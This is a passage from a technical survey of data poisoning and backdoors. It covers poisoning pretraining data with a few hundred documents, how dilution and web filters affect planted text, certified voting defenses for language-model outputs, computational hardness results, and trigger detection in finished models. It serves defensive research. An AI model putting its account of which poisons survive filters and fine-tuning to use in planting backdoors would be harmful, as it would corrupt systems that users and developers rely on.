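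However, that took about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a trigger that was less effective to begin with, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. A harder behavior may therefore need far more than 250 documents. All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the count or the fraction matters.

### Counts and fractions

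Many of the bounds in robust learning depend on η, which shrinks as the training set grows if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed. At η = 0.00016%, the 2η guarantee for deterministic learners under bounded contamination is about 0.0003%, so the poison can do almost no harm on average. The backdoor is consistent with this guarantee because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

The bounds for instance-targeted poisoning contain dη, where d is the VC dimension. If d roughly equals the number of weights and each token counts as an example, then dη is the same for all four model sizes, 420,000/20 = 21,000, because developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of weights. Hanneke and colleagues' guarantee from voting holds only if dη is below about 0.024.

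Small poisoned fractions are also a problem for spectral filters. At η = 0.00016%, the lemma behind them requires the poisoned and clean groups to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. Filters can work in practice with less separation, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that they will.

An attacker who wants broad damage still needs to poison a sizable fraction of the training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share η of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of η. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with η, the power should normally be 2, because the poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to η, and the loss near a minimum grows with the square of that distance. The powers they measured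 weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. With any positive power, though, 250 poisoned documents do less average damage as the training set grows, because η shrinks.

Adding clean text can dilute broad damage, but it doesn't reliably weaken backdoors and can even strengthen them. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples alone, and it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples until only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate in the presence of the trigger rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the trigger always appears with a particular task in the poisoned examples, so the model tends to link the behavior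 to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger break that link, and the model links the behavior to the trigger instead. The models were small and the data sets specially constructed, but the results show that a defender can't judge a batch of data safe by training on it separately.

### What filters remove

Developers already discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether this filtering removes poison. They took saved copies of web pages, replaced readers' comments with planted text, and applied the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Of the pages whose planted text survived conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed the filters, compared with 7.2% with the original comments. The filters removed most of the planted text, mainly because they discard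 most pages of this kind. They judge a whole page by its language, form and quality, and were not designed to find poison.

Hu and colleagues point out that a filter built to catch poisoned documents would need to miss almost none. If it removes 99% of them, an attacker who supplies 25,000 still gets 250 through. Rewriting the training text with another model helps against some attacks. In tests by Graf and colleagues, it removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

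Clean fine-tuning sometimes helps too. Graf and colleagues used poison to make models favor one company over a competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but fine-tuning reduced the increase to less than 3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors, possibly because clean examples can correct an opinion that appears in ordinary answers but never contain the backdoor's trigger.

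A defender with the training data can also consider where each document came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing versions of a page over time. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

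Filters can also fail on fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found fine-tuning data whose effect survived all 11 data-level defenses they tested, including spectral filters. Between half and all of the data was poisoned in those tests, so guarantees that assume a poisoned minority do not apply. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda have since reported a method that can identify the hidden trait in these data sets.

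### Splitting a pretraining set 500 ways

When models trained on separate parts of the data vote, the certificate is stated as a number of changed examples, so a larger training set doesn't weaken it. But each inserted document can narrow the winner's lead by two votes, so withstanding 250 documents takes a lead of about 500. A lead that large requires 500 models even if the vote is unanimous, and about 834 if 80% of them agree and the rest all back the same alternative.

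Training a model on each part of the data need not take more computation than training one model on all of it. Splitting the 13-billion-weight model's 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, less than a twentieth the size of the smallest model in Souly and colleagues' study. Training all 500 would take 1/500 of the original run's computation, since each has 1/500 of the weights and 1/500 of the text.

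The main drawback is that a vote among 500 very weak models is unlikely to come close to the ability of one strong model. On ImageNet, splitting the training data into just 16 parts already reduced accuracy by about two thirds. The defender could instead give every model 13 billion weights, for about the same total training computation as the single model. But each would then have one token of training text for every 25 weights, and producing an answer would take 500 times as much computation.

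Larger training sets help because the number of parts can stay at 500. With 10 trillion tokens, each part would have 20 billion, enough for a model with a billion weights. Without the defense, the developer could train a single model with 500 billion weights on the same data. For behaviors that need more poison, the models would have to be smaller still, since withstanding 2,500 poisoned documents takes at least 5,000 models. If the lethal dose conjecture is right and the models use their data as efficiently as possible, no other defense can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor.

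### Certificates for generated text

Voting is more realistic for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Every model can start from the same network, already trained on language, so a small part of the data may be enough to train each model for the task. The defender also needs to store only the small changes that fine-tuning makes to the network for each model.

The remaining difficulty is that a language model outputs a sequence. If an attacker changes one token, the model chooses every later token in a different context, so the certificates for those tokens no longer apply. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) handles this with a vote on each token. Each model takes the prompt and the answer so far and votes for the next token, and the winning token is added to the answer before the next vote. The certificate for an answer is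 the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

For example, suppose 20 models vote 20 to 0 on the first token, 17 to 3 on the second and 12 to 7 on the third, with one vote for something else. If ties count against the winner, the three certificates are 9, 6 and 2. Two changes to the training data can't change the first token, so the models vote on the second token in the same context as before. That token therefore stays the same, and so does the third. The first two tokens together have a certificate of 6, but the close vote on the third lowers the certificate for the whole answer to 2, and adding more tokens couldn't raise it.

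Many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. Suppose that after a dangerous request, 9 of 20 models vote to begin with "Sorry", 8 with "I", 1 with "Sure" and 2 with other words. A single change could harmlessly replace "Sorry" with "I". To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both leading words until neither is ahead of it. Four changes aren't enough, because they leave "Sure" with 5 votes and either "Sorry" or "I" with at least 7. For a longer harmful phrase, the defender repeats the calculation at each token, as if the model had already written the phrase up to that point. The attacker has to win every one of these votes, so the guarantee is as strong as the hardest vote to win. It covers only that exact phrase, and a paraphrase needs its own certificate.

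Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on each. Training took less than two hours on one GPU. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. They don't report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all the data, so the loss of accuracy from splitting it is unknown. Answers took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, although running the 500 models in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

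Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the models share the computation of the earlier layers. This made answering about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

Preference data gave weaker guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker split a standard human-preference dataset into 20 parts and fine-tuned three models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify per answer, as a range over the three models. The run-off is the two-round vote of Rezaei and colleagues.

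| Changes to the data | Answer stays the same, plain vote | Answer stays the same, run-off | Attacker can't force the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8–6.3 tokens | 8.0–8.3 tokens | 20–25 tokens |
| 5 | 1.3–2.1 tokens | 3.2–4.5 tokens | 18–22 tokens |
| 9 | 0.3–0.5 tokens | 0.8–1.3 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

Voting on phrases instead of single tokens needs fewer rounds, but the votes may be split among slightly different wordings. With five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar to those from single-token voting at the start of an answer and stronger later on. This was partly because the models tended to converge on the same stock refusals, which are easy to certify but not very useful.

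Voting weakened much larger attacks than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger question made the models mention a chosen company, politician or topic. The vote over 20 parts reduced the attack's success in all 24 comparisons with a single model, in the worst case from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificates can't explain this, since at that level nearly every part contains poison. Some of the reduction may also come from shorter training. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each model in the vote for only 250, with no 250-step single model for comparison.

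These certificates cover only changes to the fine-tuning data. The models share one pretrained network, so a backdoor already in that network could affect every vote, and splitting the fine-tuning data offers no guarantee against it. In experiments, Hu and colleagues found that such a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning.

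## What poisoned data makes computationally hard

A defender can have enough data to learn an accurate classifier but no feasible way to compute it. Suppose a spam filter's labels depend on a secret 128-bit key, and a wrong key gives the correct label only about half the time. With 200 clean examples, the right key is almost certainly the only one that fits them all. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. If the defender can only try them one at a time, a computer that tests a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to test them all.

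The error limits η/(1 − η), 2η and η + ε do not account for computation time, because they apply to a learner that can search the whole class. In the key example, this search is hard even with clean data. In other problems, a fast method works on clean data but fails on poisoned data, which raises the question of how much of the loss a better algorithm could recover.

### Statistical queries

Much of the evidence concerns algorithms in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. An SQ algorithm accesses the data only through queries for the average of some function, such as the share of messages that contain the word "free" and are spam. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. A defender with n examples can answer such a query to within about 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. The number of queries serves as a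 proxy for running time.

The model covers most methods in common use. Gradient descent computes each step from an average over examples, and the filter from robust statistics can also run using only averages.

A statistical query (SQ) lower bound proves that every SQ algorithm for a problem needs either a huge number of queries or a tiny tolerance. The proof doesn't rest on any unproven assumption, but it doesn't cover algorithms that use the examples in other ways. The standard example is a label that depends on whether a message contains an odd or even number of certain words. SQ algorithms can't find those words in feasible time, but with clean data a defender can find them quickly by solving a system of linear equations. An SQ lower bound is strong evidence that a problem is hard, but it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another type.

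### A mean hidden in one direction

In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) applied this approach to estimating the mean of normally distributed data in p dimensions when an attacker can remove and add points up to a fraction η. About p/η² points are enough for an error of order η, which is the best possible. The filter's error is of order η√log(1/η), and they proved that no polynomial-time SQ algorithm can improve on that order. The loss is modest, since √log(1/η), leaving out constants, is 1.7 when η is 5% and 3.7 when η is one in a million.

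In their proof, the mean is hidden along a single direction v, chosen at random. In every direction perpendicular to v, the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Along v, the clean points have a mean of, say, 100η. The attacker removes some points and adds others until the average position along v, the average square, the average cube and so on, up to some power, match those of a normal distribution with mean 0. The smaller η is, the more of these averages, called moments, the attacker can match. If the defender can't tell these data from harmless data centered at 0, any estimate will be far off in one of the two cases.

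Suppose p is 10,000 and the attacker has matched the first three moments. The fourth moments could reveal v, but there are on the order of p⁴ = 10¹⁶ of them to check. Checking random directions doesn't help either, because a random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with v. The anomaly in the fourth moment shrinks with the fourth power of the cosine, here to a hundred-millionth of its size along v. With unlimited time, the defender could search a grid of directions fine enough that one would be close enough to v to show the anomaly, but the size of that grid grows exponentially with p.

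An SQ algorithm needs time at least p raised to a power of order log(1/η)^(1/4) to get an error of order η. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this error in time p raised to a power of order √log(1/η), by extending the filter to higher moments. For a fixed η, both time bounds are polynomials in p whose powers grow slowly as η shrinks, so the barrier is much lower than for the secret key.

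The lower bound also requires an attacker who can remove clean points. If the attacker can only add points, another 2017 algorithm reaches an error of order η in polynomial time.

For two related problems, poisoning affects how much data an efficient method needs, even if the attacker can only add points. One is estimating the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2. On clean data, the sample covariance does this with on the order of p points. When a small fraction of the data is poisoned, on the order of p points are still enough in principle, but the known polynomial-time methods use about p². For p = 10,000, they use about 100 million points rather than tens of thousands. Any SQ algorithm that uses substantially fewer than p² points takes exponential time.

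The other problem is to estimate a mean that is zero in all but k of its p coordinates. With k = 100 and p = 1,000,000, about k log p = 1,400 points are enough in principle, with or without poison, again ignoring constants. With poison, the known efficient methods need about k² log p = 140,000 points, and the SQ lower bound nearly matches this. In both problems the poison alone creates the gap, since efficient methods for clean data need only the smaller number.

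### Clean inputs with corrupted responses

Sometimes the defender can trust the features in the training data but not the responses attached to them. A company might record the features of its own messages but rely on strangers to report how useful each one was. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* for linear regression, where the true response is a weighted sum of p normally distributed features plus noise of standard deviation σ. With probability η, the attacker may replace a response with any value, including one that depends on the features.

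A fast method called median regression picks the weights that minimize the total absolute error. With n examples, the distance between its weights and the true ones is of order

σ(√(p/n) + η).

The second term doesn't shrink with more data. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the best possible error is of order

σ(√(p/n) + η/√log(nη²/p + e)),

where e is about 2.718. This does go to zero as n grows, even if η stays at 10%. An earlier paper had claimed to prove that clean inputs give no such advantage, but its proof was wrong.

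With one feature, the better estimate is easy to compute. A false response of a given size tilts the fitted line less when the input is far from zero, so the defender keeps only the examples with large inputs and applies median regression to those. The attacker can't fake a large input, because the inputs are clean. When the number of features p is large, this selection no longer works, because nearly all inputs have a length close to √p and each is large only in some directions. The defender has to use a different subset for each direction and search over all directions, which is computationally infeasible.

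The SQ lower bound suggests that no efficient algorithm can reach much lower error without many more examples. To reduce the error to δσ, with δ well below η, an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance that corresponds to at least p^(c(η/δ)²) examples, for some constant c. Halving δ quadruples the exponent. The paper proves a similar lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data.

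The defender's loss is again modest at realistic sizes. With η = 10%, p = 100 and 10 million examples, the two error formulas give about 0.10σ and 0.04σ. The advantage also disappears if the attacker can choose which responses to corrupt after seeing the inputs, because no method can then achieve a better order of error than median regression.

The gap is larger when most responses are corrupted. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a share α of the responses is exactly right and that the attacker chooses the errors in the rest without seeing the inputs. About p/α examples are then enough to determine the weights exactly, but the best known polynomial-time methods need about p/α². With p = 1,000 features and α = 1%, that is 100,000 examples compared with 10 million. The paper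 proves that efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithms need at least about √p/α² examples, so the 1/α² factor is unavoidable for them, but whether the dependence on p can be improved remains open.

### Choosing which examples to corrupt

Malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the attacker may replace, is easier for a defender than bounded contamination, where the attacker chooses them. With unlimited time the difference is small, because ERM keeps the error at order η in both cases. Blanc and colleagues found that with limited time, the size of the difference depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of inputs.

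If it must, the two models are nearly equivalent. Suppose an efficient learner has an error of at most e₀ under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the distribution. Then an efficient learner exists whose error under bounded contamination at the same rate is at most

1.01 · (e₀(1 − η) + η).

For η = 10% and the best possible e₀ of 11.1%, this is 20.2%, just above the limit of 2η for deterministic hypotheses.

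The proof treats each replacement as a deletion followed by an addition. Malicious noise already allows additions. Deleting a fraction η of the clean mail leaves something that looks like a clean sample from a slightly different stream of mail. A learner that works for every distribution also works for that stream, with error at most e₀. The deleted mail makes up a share η of the original stream, and in the worst case the learner gets all of it wrong, so its error on the original stream is at most e₀(1 − η) + η.

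The attacker under bounded contamination also sees the whole sample before choosing the poison. Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant had already shown that this knowledge gives an attacker little extra power, but their method needs a lot of data to make the risk of failure low. On clean data, the usual remedy is to train on several separate parts and use another part to pick the best result. That can fail here because the attacker can coordinate the poison across all the parts. Blanc and colleagues instead combine all the results at random and prove that their average error is reliably low.

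### A gap built from cryptography

When a learner is designed for one known distribution and can rely on facts about it, the rates of malicious noise and bounded contamination that can be tolerated efficiently can differ by any factor. For any ratio r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient learner can learn under bounded contamination at 1/r of that rate. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of cryptography depends on.

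In the mail version of the construction, about half of all messages are "key messages", which fall into many blocks. All the messages in a block have the same label, and the blocks' labels together spell out a codeword. The remaining "value messages" get their labels from a pseudorandom function whose key comes from the codeword. Anyone with the key can compute these labels quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell them from coin flips, however many it has seen. Such functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

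Under malicious noise, the attacker can add wrongly labeled messages to a block, but the genuine ones mostly remain. The learner knows how many genuine messages to expect in each block. If only one label appears that often, it must be the right one. If both do, the learner marks the block with a question mark. The attacker can force question marks on only a small share of blocks, and the code is designed so that only a few codewords fit the rest. The learner turns each of these codewords into possible keys and tests the keys on the value messages.

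Under bounded contamination, the attacker can erase the codeword without leaving question marks. Every codeword contains very few spam blocks, and the attacker relabels all the messages in them as "not spam", so the key messages look the same whatever the key is. An efficient learner can only guess the labels of the value messages, so it is wrong on about a quarter of all mail. A learner with unlimited time could still find the key by trying every key.

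With the constants in the proof, large ratios require very low rates. When the rate for bounded contamination is 0.0015%, the rate for malicious noise is 0.013%, about nine times as high. A ratio of 40 would need a rate of about one in 10^24, which is less than one poisoned example in any real data set. The classes are also artificial, and it remains open whether a natural class has a large gap.

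Many learners can't have a large gap. Blanc and colleagues consider learners that ignore contradictory examples, so their output doesn't change if someone adds the same message twice, once as spam and once as not spam. A learner that uses only averages of a feature multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) is one example, because the two copies cancel. If an efficient learner of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some efficient learner tolerates bounded contamination at any rate below η/2, with almost the same error.

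The factor of two arises because an attacker who can only add messages needs two to imitate a replacement, one to cancel the genuine message and another to take its place. No general method can reduce this factor, again assuming one-way functions. In the example that proves this, the key messages make up somewhat more than η of all mail. An attacker who can choose which messages to replace turns half of the key messages into contradictions of the other half, so they all cancel. The factor of two doesn't apply to the learner for the class with the large gap, because that learner uses contradictions as evidence of tampering instead of letting them cancel.

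### Reaching the best error in feasible time

Klivans and colleagues showed in September 2026 that a defender can reach η + ε under bounded contamination without an exhaustive search. Their first algorithm needs a clean, unlabeled reference sample and an ERM oracle, a subroutine that returns the function in the class with the fewest errors on any labeled data set. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a mixture that contains one arbitrary function from the class.
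2. In each round, take a majority vote among functions drawn at random from the mixture.
3. Use the oracle to look for a function c on which the votes so far have done badly. A vote does badly on c if it disagrees with c on a larger share of inputs than the attacker would have had to corrupt if c were the truth.
4. Give c some weight in the mixture and start the next round.

The final filter picks a random round for each message and uses that round's vote. The score of c is the excess in step 3. In each round, the average score over the current mixture is at most about ε. A general theorem about this kind of repeated updating then implies that no single function's score, averaged over all the rounds, can be much higher than that. This bound covers the true function, although the algorithm never learns which function that is. The final filter's error is therefore at most the share of data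 the attacker actually changed, plus about ε.

For a class of VC dimension d, the algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² poisoned examples, d·log(1/ε)/ε⁴ reference inputs and 1/ε⁴ calls to the oracle. The constants are large, and the stated number of rounds, (300/ε)⁴, is 81 trillion at ε = 0.1. The oracle can also be infeasible to implement, since ERM is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear filters.

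Their second algorithm doesn't need the oracle if low-degree polynomials approximate the class well on clean inputs. It keeps a polynomial instead of a mixture, and in every round it filters the remaining data using weights that depend on the current polynomial. Repeated filtering is safe because, apart from a small initial loss, the filter removes no more clean examples than poisoned ones. An earlier version of the proof needed a stricter condition on the class, and Klivans and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete the proof under the weaker condition.

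If the polynomials have degree ℓ, the amount of data and the running time both grow as p to a power of order ℓ. For evenly distributed yes/no features, the running times include:

| Class | Running time, leaving out constants and log factors in the power | Power of p at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A single linear filter | p^(1/ε²) | 100 |
| Decision trees of size 100 | p^(log(100/ε)) | 7 |

For filters that flag a message only if each of k linear scores is above its cutoff, the exponent on p, the number of features, is now about log(k)/ε² in the running time. It was about log(k)/ε⁸ for the earlier algorithm that reached 2η, which is a million times larger at ε = 0.1. But at that ε, even a single linear filter with 100 features takes p^100 = 10^200 steps.

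Both algorithms assume a fixed distribution of clean inputs that the defender can sample. The paper on the earlier algorithm, also by Klivans and colleagues, cites strong evidence that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the inputs can follow any distribution, even linear filters seem computationally hard to learn from noisy labels.

For normally distributed inputs and evenly distributed yes/no features, SQ lower bounds had already shown that, for all natural classes, efficient learning with label-only contamination requires low-degree polynomials that approximate the class in a weaker sense. Klivans and colleagues prove that this weaker approximation is also enough under bounded contamination. So under these distributions, if an SQ algorithm can feasibly learn such a class when the attacker corrupts only labels, a feasible method also exists when the attacker corrupts the inputs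 too. That method can be much less efficient, because the power of p may rise from ℓ to about ℓ²/ε⁴. This result is compatible with the cryptographic gap, where the attacker only had to change labels.

### Measuring how fragile a data set is

A defender might also want to know how many labels an attacker must change to get one particular message misclassified. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness of a data set as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the attacker's label. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

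The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a training set. Take a network of three points, A, B and C, with a link between each pair:

| Words in the message | Label |
|---|---|
| A | not spam |
| B | not spam |
| C | not spam |
| A, B, X | spam |
| B, C, X | spam |
| A, C, X | spam |

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags it as spam if the total is positive. The target contains only X, and the attacker wants it to pass, so X can't have a positive weight. The filter can then flag "A, B, X" only if A or B has a positive weight, which contradicts one of the first three labels. So the attacker must relabel "A", "B", or "A, B, X". The same holds for the other two pairs.

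The attacker needs two changes to deal with all three pairs. If the attacker relabels "A" and "B" as spam, weights of 3 for A and B and −1 for C and X fit all the labels and let the target pass. In general, the attacker must find the smallest set of points that touches every link. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

The example works only if the filter has no constant term. A filter with a constant term could flag every message of two or more words, which would fit all six labels and pass the target without any changes. Adding enough blank messages labeled "spam" prevents this.

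For real data, Gupta and colleagues compute a range instead of the exact number. For the lower limit, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add these up. The sum can't exceed the true number, because the label changes a classifier requires on the whole set are divided among the parts, and each part's minimum is at most the number of changes that fall in it. For an upper limit, they can take any classifier that gives the target the attacker's label and count the training labels it contradicts.

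In tests on 15 public data sets, the average robustness was as low as 3%. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, after two labels were changed from 0 to 4, there was a linear classifier that fit the data and classified a particular 0 as a 4. Whether training would produce that classifier depends on the learning algorithm, which the definition doesn't specify.

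## Detecting triggers when the function class is learnable

Every attack described so far poisons the training data. A supplier who sells finished filters can instead edit the function itself, which leaves no poisoned data set to clean or split. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender can still prove in that situation. Their defender can read all of the finished function's code or weights and must decide whether a single incoming input is a trigger.

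Checking a given input for a trigger is a narrower task than judging the whole function. Some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient defender who has only the weights and no particular input to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has any trigger patch is among the hardest problems in a class thought to lie beyond NP.

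### The game

Christiano and colleagues define their problem as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may differ from f on at most a share ρ of ordinary inputs. This share is the disagreement rate.
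4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins by accepting in the first case and rejecting in the second. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

In the mail example, the defender has bought a filter and has a stream of ordinary unlabeled mail. They can label that mail only by running the suspect filter on it, so they never see the original filter's answers directly. Because there are only two labels, recognizing the trigger is the same as working out what the original filter would have answered.

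### Why chance has to pick the trigger

An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original. Choosing the trigger at random prevents this, but only if the attacker has to commit to the original function f before seeing the trigger.

Suppose there are 2^20 (about a million) equally likely messages, and each filter in the class flags exactly one of them. The VC dimension d is 1, and any two filters differ on just two messages. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the filter that flags x* as the original and one that flags another random message as the backdoored version, which removes an existing exception instead of adding one. Whether the filter was the original or the backdoored version, the defender would receive a filter that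 flags one random message, along with a different random message that it lets through. (The attacker can also match the rare cases where the message received is the one flagged.) No method could therefore beat a coin flip, even for a class this simple.

In the actual game, the attacker first commits to a filter that flags only one message, a. The trigger is almost certainly a different message, which the original filter passes, so the backdoored filter must flag it. A random message has only a one-in-a-million chance of being the one its filter flags. A defender who rejects flagged messages and accepts all others therefore wins with probability 1 − 2^−20.

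### Learning from the suspect function's own answers

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is 1 − Θ(dρ), or one half if that is larger. Christiano and colleagues give a defense that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dρ, and an attack against which no defense wins with probability greater than 1 − (d − 1)ρ/2, as long as these values are above one half.

As in the voting defense against targeted poisoning, the predictions come from the learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, whose expected error after m − 1 labeled examples is at most d/m. The defender proceeds as follows:

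1. Draw m − 1 random inputs and label them with the given function, where m is just above 1/(5ρ).
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the suspect input.
3. Repeat this r times with fresh samples.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the given function's own answer.

If the defender has the original function, every label in every sample is correct. On average, at most a fraction d/m of the predictions are wrong. A false alarm would occur if more than half were wrong, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 2d/m.

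If the defender has the backdoored function, the predictions should match f(x*) and so differ from f*(x*). A prediction can fail because the sample includes an input on which f and f* differ, which happens with probability at most (m − 1)ρ, or one fifth. It can also fail because the learner gets x* wrong even though all the sample's labels match f. The defender misses the trigger only if at least a quarter of the predictions fail in the same way. Because the samples are independent, the probability that at least a quarter fail in the first way is at most e^(−r/200), which the defender can make negligible by repeating more often. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a quarter fail in the second way is at most 4d/m.

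Averaging the two cases gives a failure probability of about 3d/m, which is less than 15dρ. More repetitions can't reduce this part, because some inputs are hard to predict from any sample, and most of the votes on them may be wrong at the same time. The proof also needs a random trigger here, because the learner's error rate is an average over inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* would choose one of the hard ones.

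The limit on any defender comes from a distribution like the one with rare senders, here with d − 1 rare inputs, each with probability ρ. The original function labels the rare inputs at random, and the backdoored one differs only on x*. When the input is rare, the defender sees a randomly labeled function and a random rare input whether the function is original or backdoored, so they can only guess. Rare inputs come up with probability (d − 1)ρ, and the defender loses on half of them.

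For example, a linear filter that weighs 20 features and has no constant term has d = 20. If ρ is one in 10,000, each sample has 2,000 messages and at most a 20% chance of containing one on which the two filters differ. The learner's error is at most 20/2,001, or about 1%. With 2,000 repetitions, the defender raises a false alarm at most 2% of the time and misses the trigger at most about 4% of the time, so they win at least about 97% of games. No method can guarantee more than 99.9%. The defender needs four million messages, but the suspect filter labels them all.

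A confidence of 97% means less in practice than in the game, where half of the inputs are triggers. If one incoming message in 10,000 is a trigger, a 2% false-alarm rate means about 200 false alarms for each trigger.

### The parallel with poisoned training data

Christiano and colleagues adapted their proof from Hanneke and colleagues' proof for instance-targeted poisoning. In both settings, the test input is chosen at random and the attacker then responds to it. Christiano and colleagues replace the poisoned fraction η with the disagreement rate ρ, and the training data with inputs labeled by the suspect function.

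| | Targeted poisoning | Backdoored function |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may alter | A fraction η of the training set | The answers on a share ρ of ordinary inputs |
| What the defender learns from | The poisoned training set | Random inputs labeled by the given function |
| Size of each sample | About 1/(7η) | About 1/(5ρ) |
| Samples the attacker can spoil | About one in seven | At most one in five on average |
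| Failure rate of the voting method | At most 42dη | At most 15dρ |
| Failure rate that no method can avoid | dη/32, up to 1% | (d − 1)ρ/2, up to 50% |

Here the defender can draw as many fresh samples as they like, whereas a defender with a poisoned training set must divide a fixed number of examples among the votes. The attacker, having fixed f*, also can't choose which samples are corrupted.

Instead of voting, the defender can pick a function at random from the class, with a probability that falls exponentially with its distance from the given one, and compare the two functions' outputs on the suspect input. This achieves the same confidence up to a logarithmic factor. Both methods replace the given function with a more typical one nearby. When ρ is far below 1/d, a backdoored function must be unusual for its class, so the typical function is unlikely to have the same output on the trigger.

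### Defenders with limited time

The learner in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for every δ, a polynomial-time defender wins with confidence 1 − δ whenever ρ is below some polynomially small limit. The limit on ρ is necessary because even a defender with unlimited time fails when ρ is too large.

Any class with an efficient PAC learner is efficiently defendable. The defender runs the same vote but uses the PAC learner for the predictions, with its error and its chance of failure each set to δ/12. For δ = 1%, 922 votes are enough. Linear filters are one such class. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that each labeled example is a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy them all. The learner doesn't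 need to tolerate wrong labels, because a sample with no labels that disagree with f is a clean sample of f, and the vote can tolerate wrong predictions from the other samples.

The converse is false, because some defendable classes are not learnable. One example is a class of 2^n random functions on n-bit inputs. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* and a defender who accepts everything wins. But no efficient algorithm can learn the class, because a random function has no pattern to find. In a less trivial version, each function also has one special input with its own label, written separately in its description. The attacker can plant a backdoor there, but the defender can check the description to see whether the suspect input is the special one.

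These examples are artificial, and evaluating their functions efficiently requires access to a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace this source. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and suggest polynomial-size Boolean formulas as a candidate.

The class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The theorem holds even if f* differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs. An efficient defender then does essentially no better than a coin flip, although one with unlimited time would almost always win. For circuits that take a million bits to describe, d is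 at most a million, so with n = 100 the voting method would fail less than once in 10^22 games.

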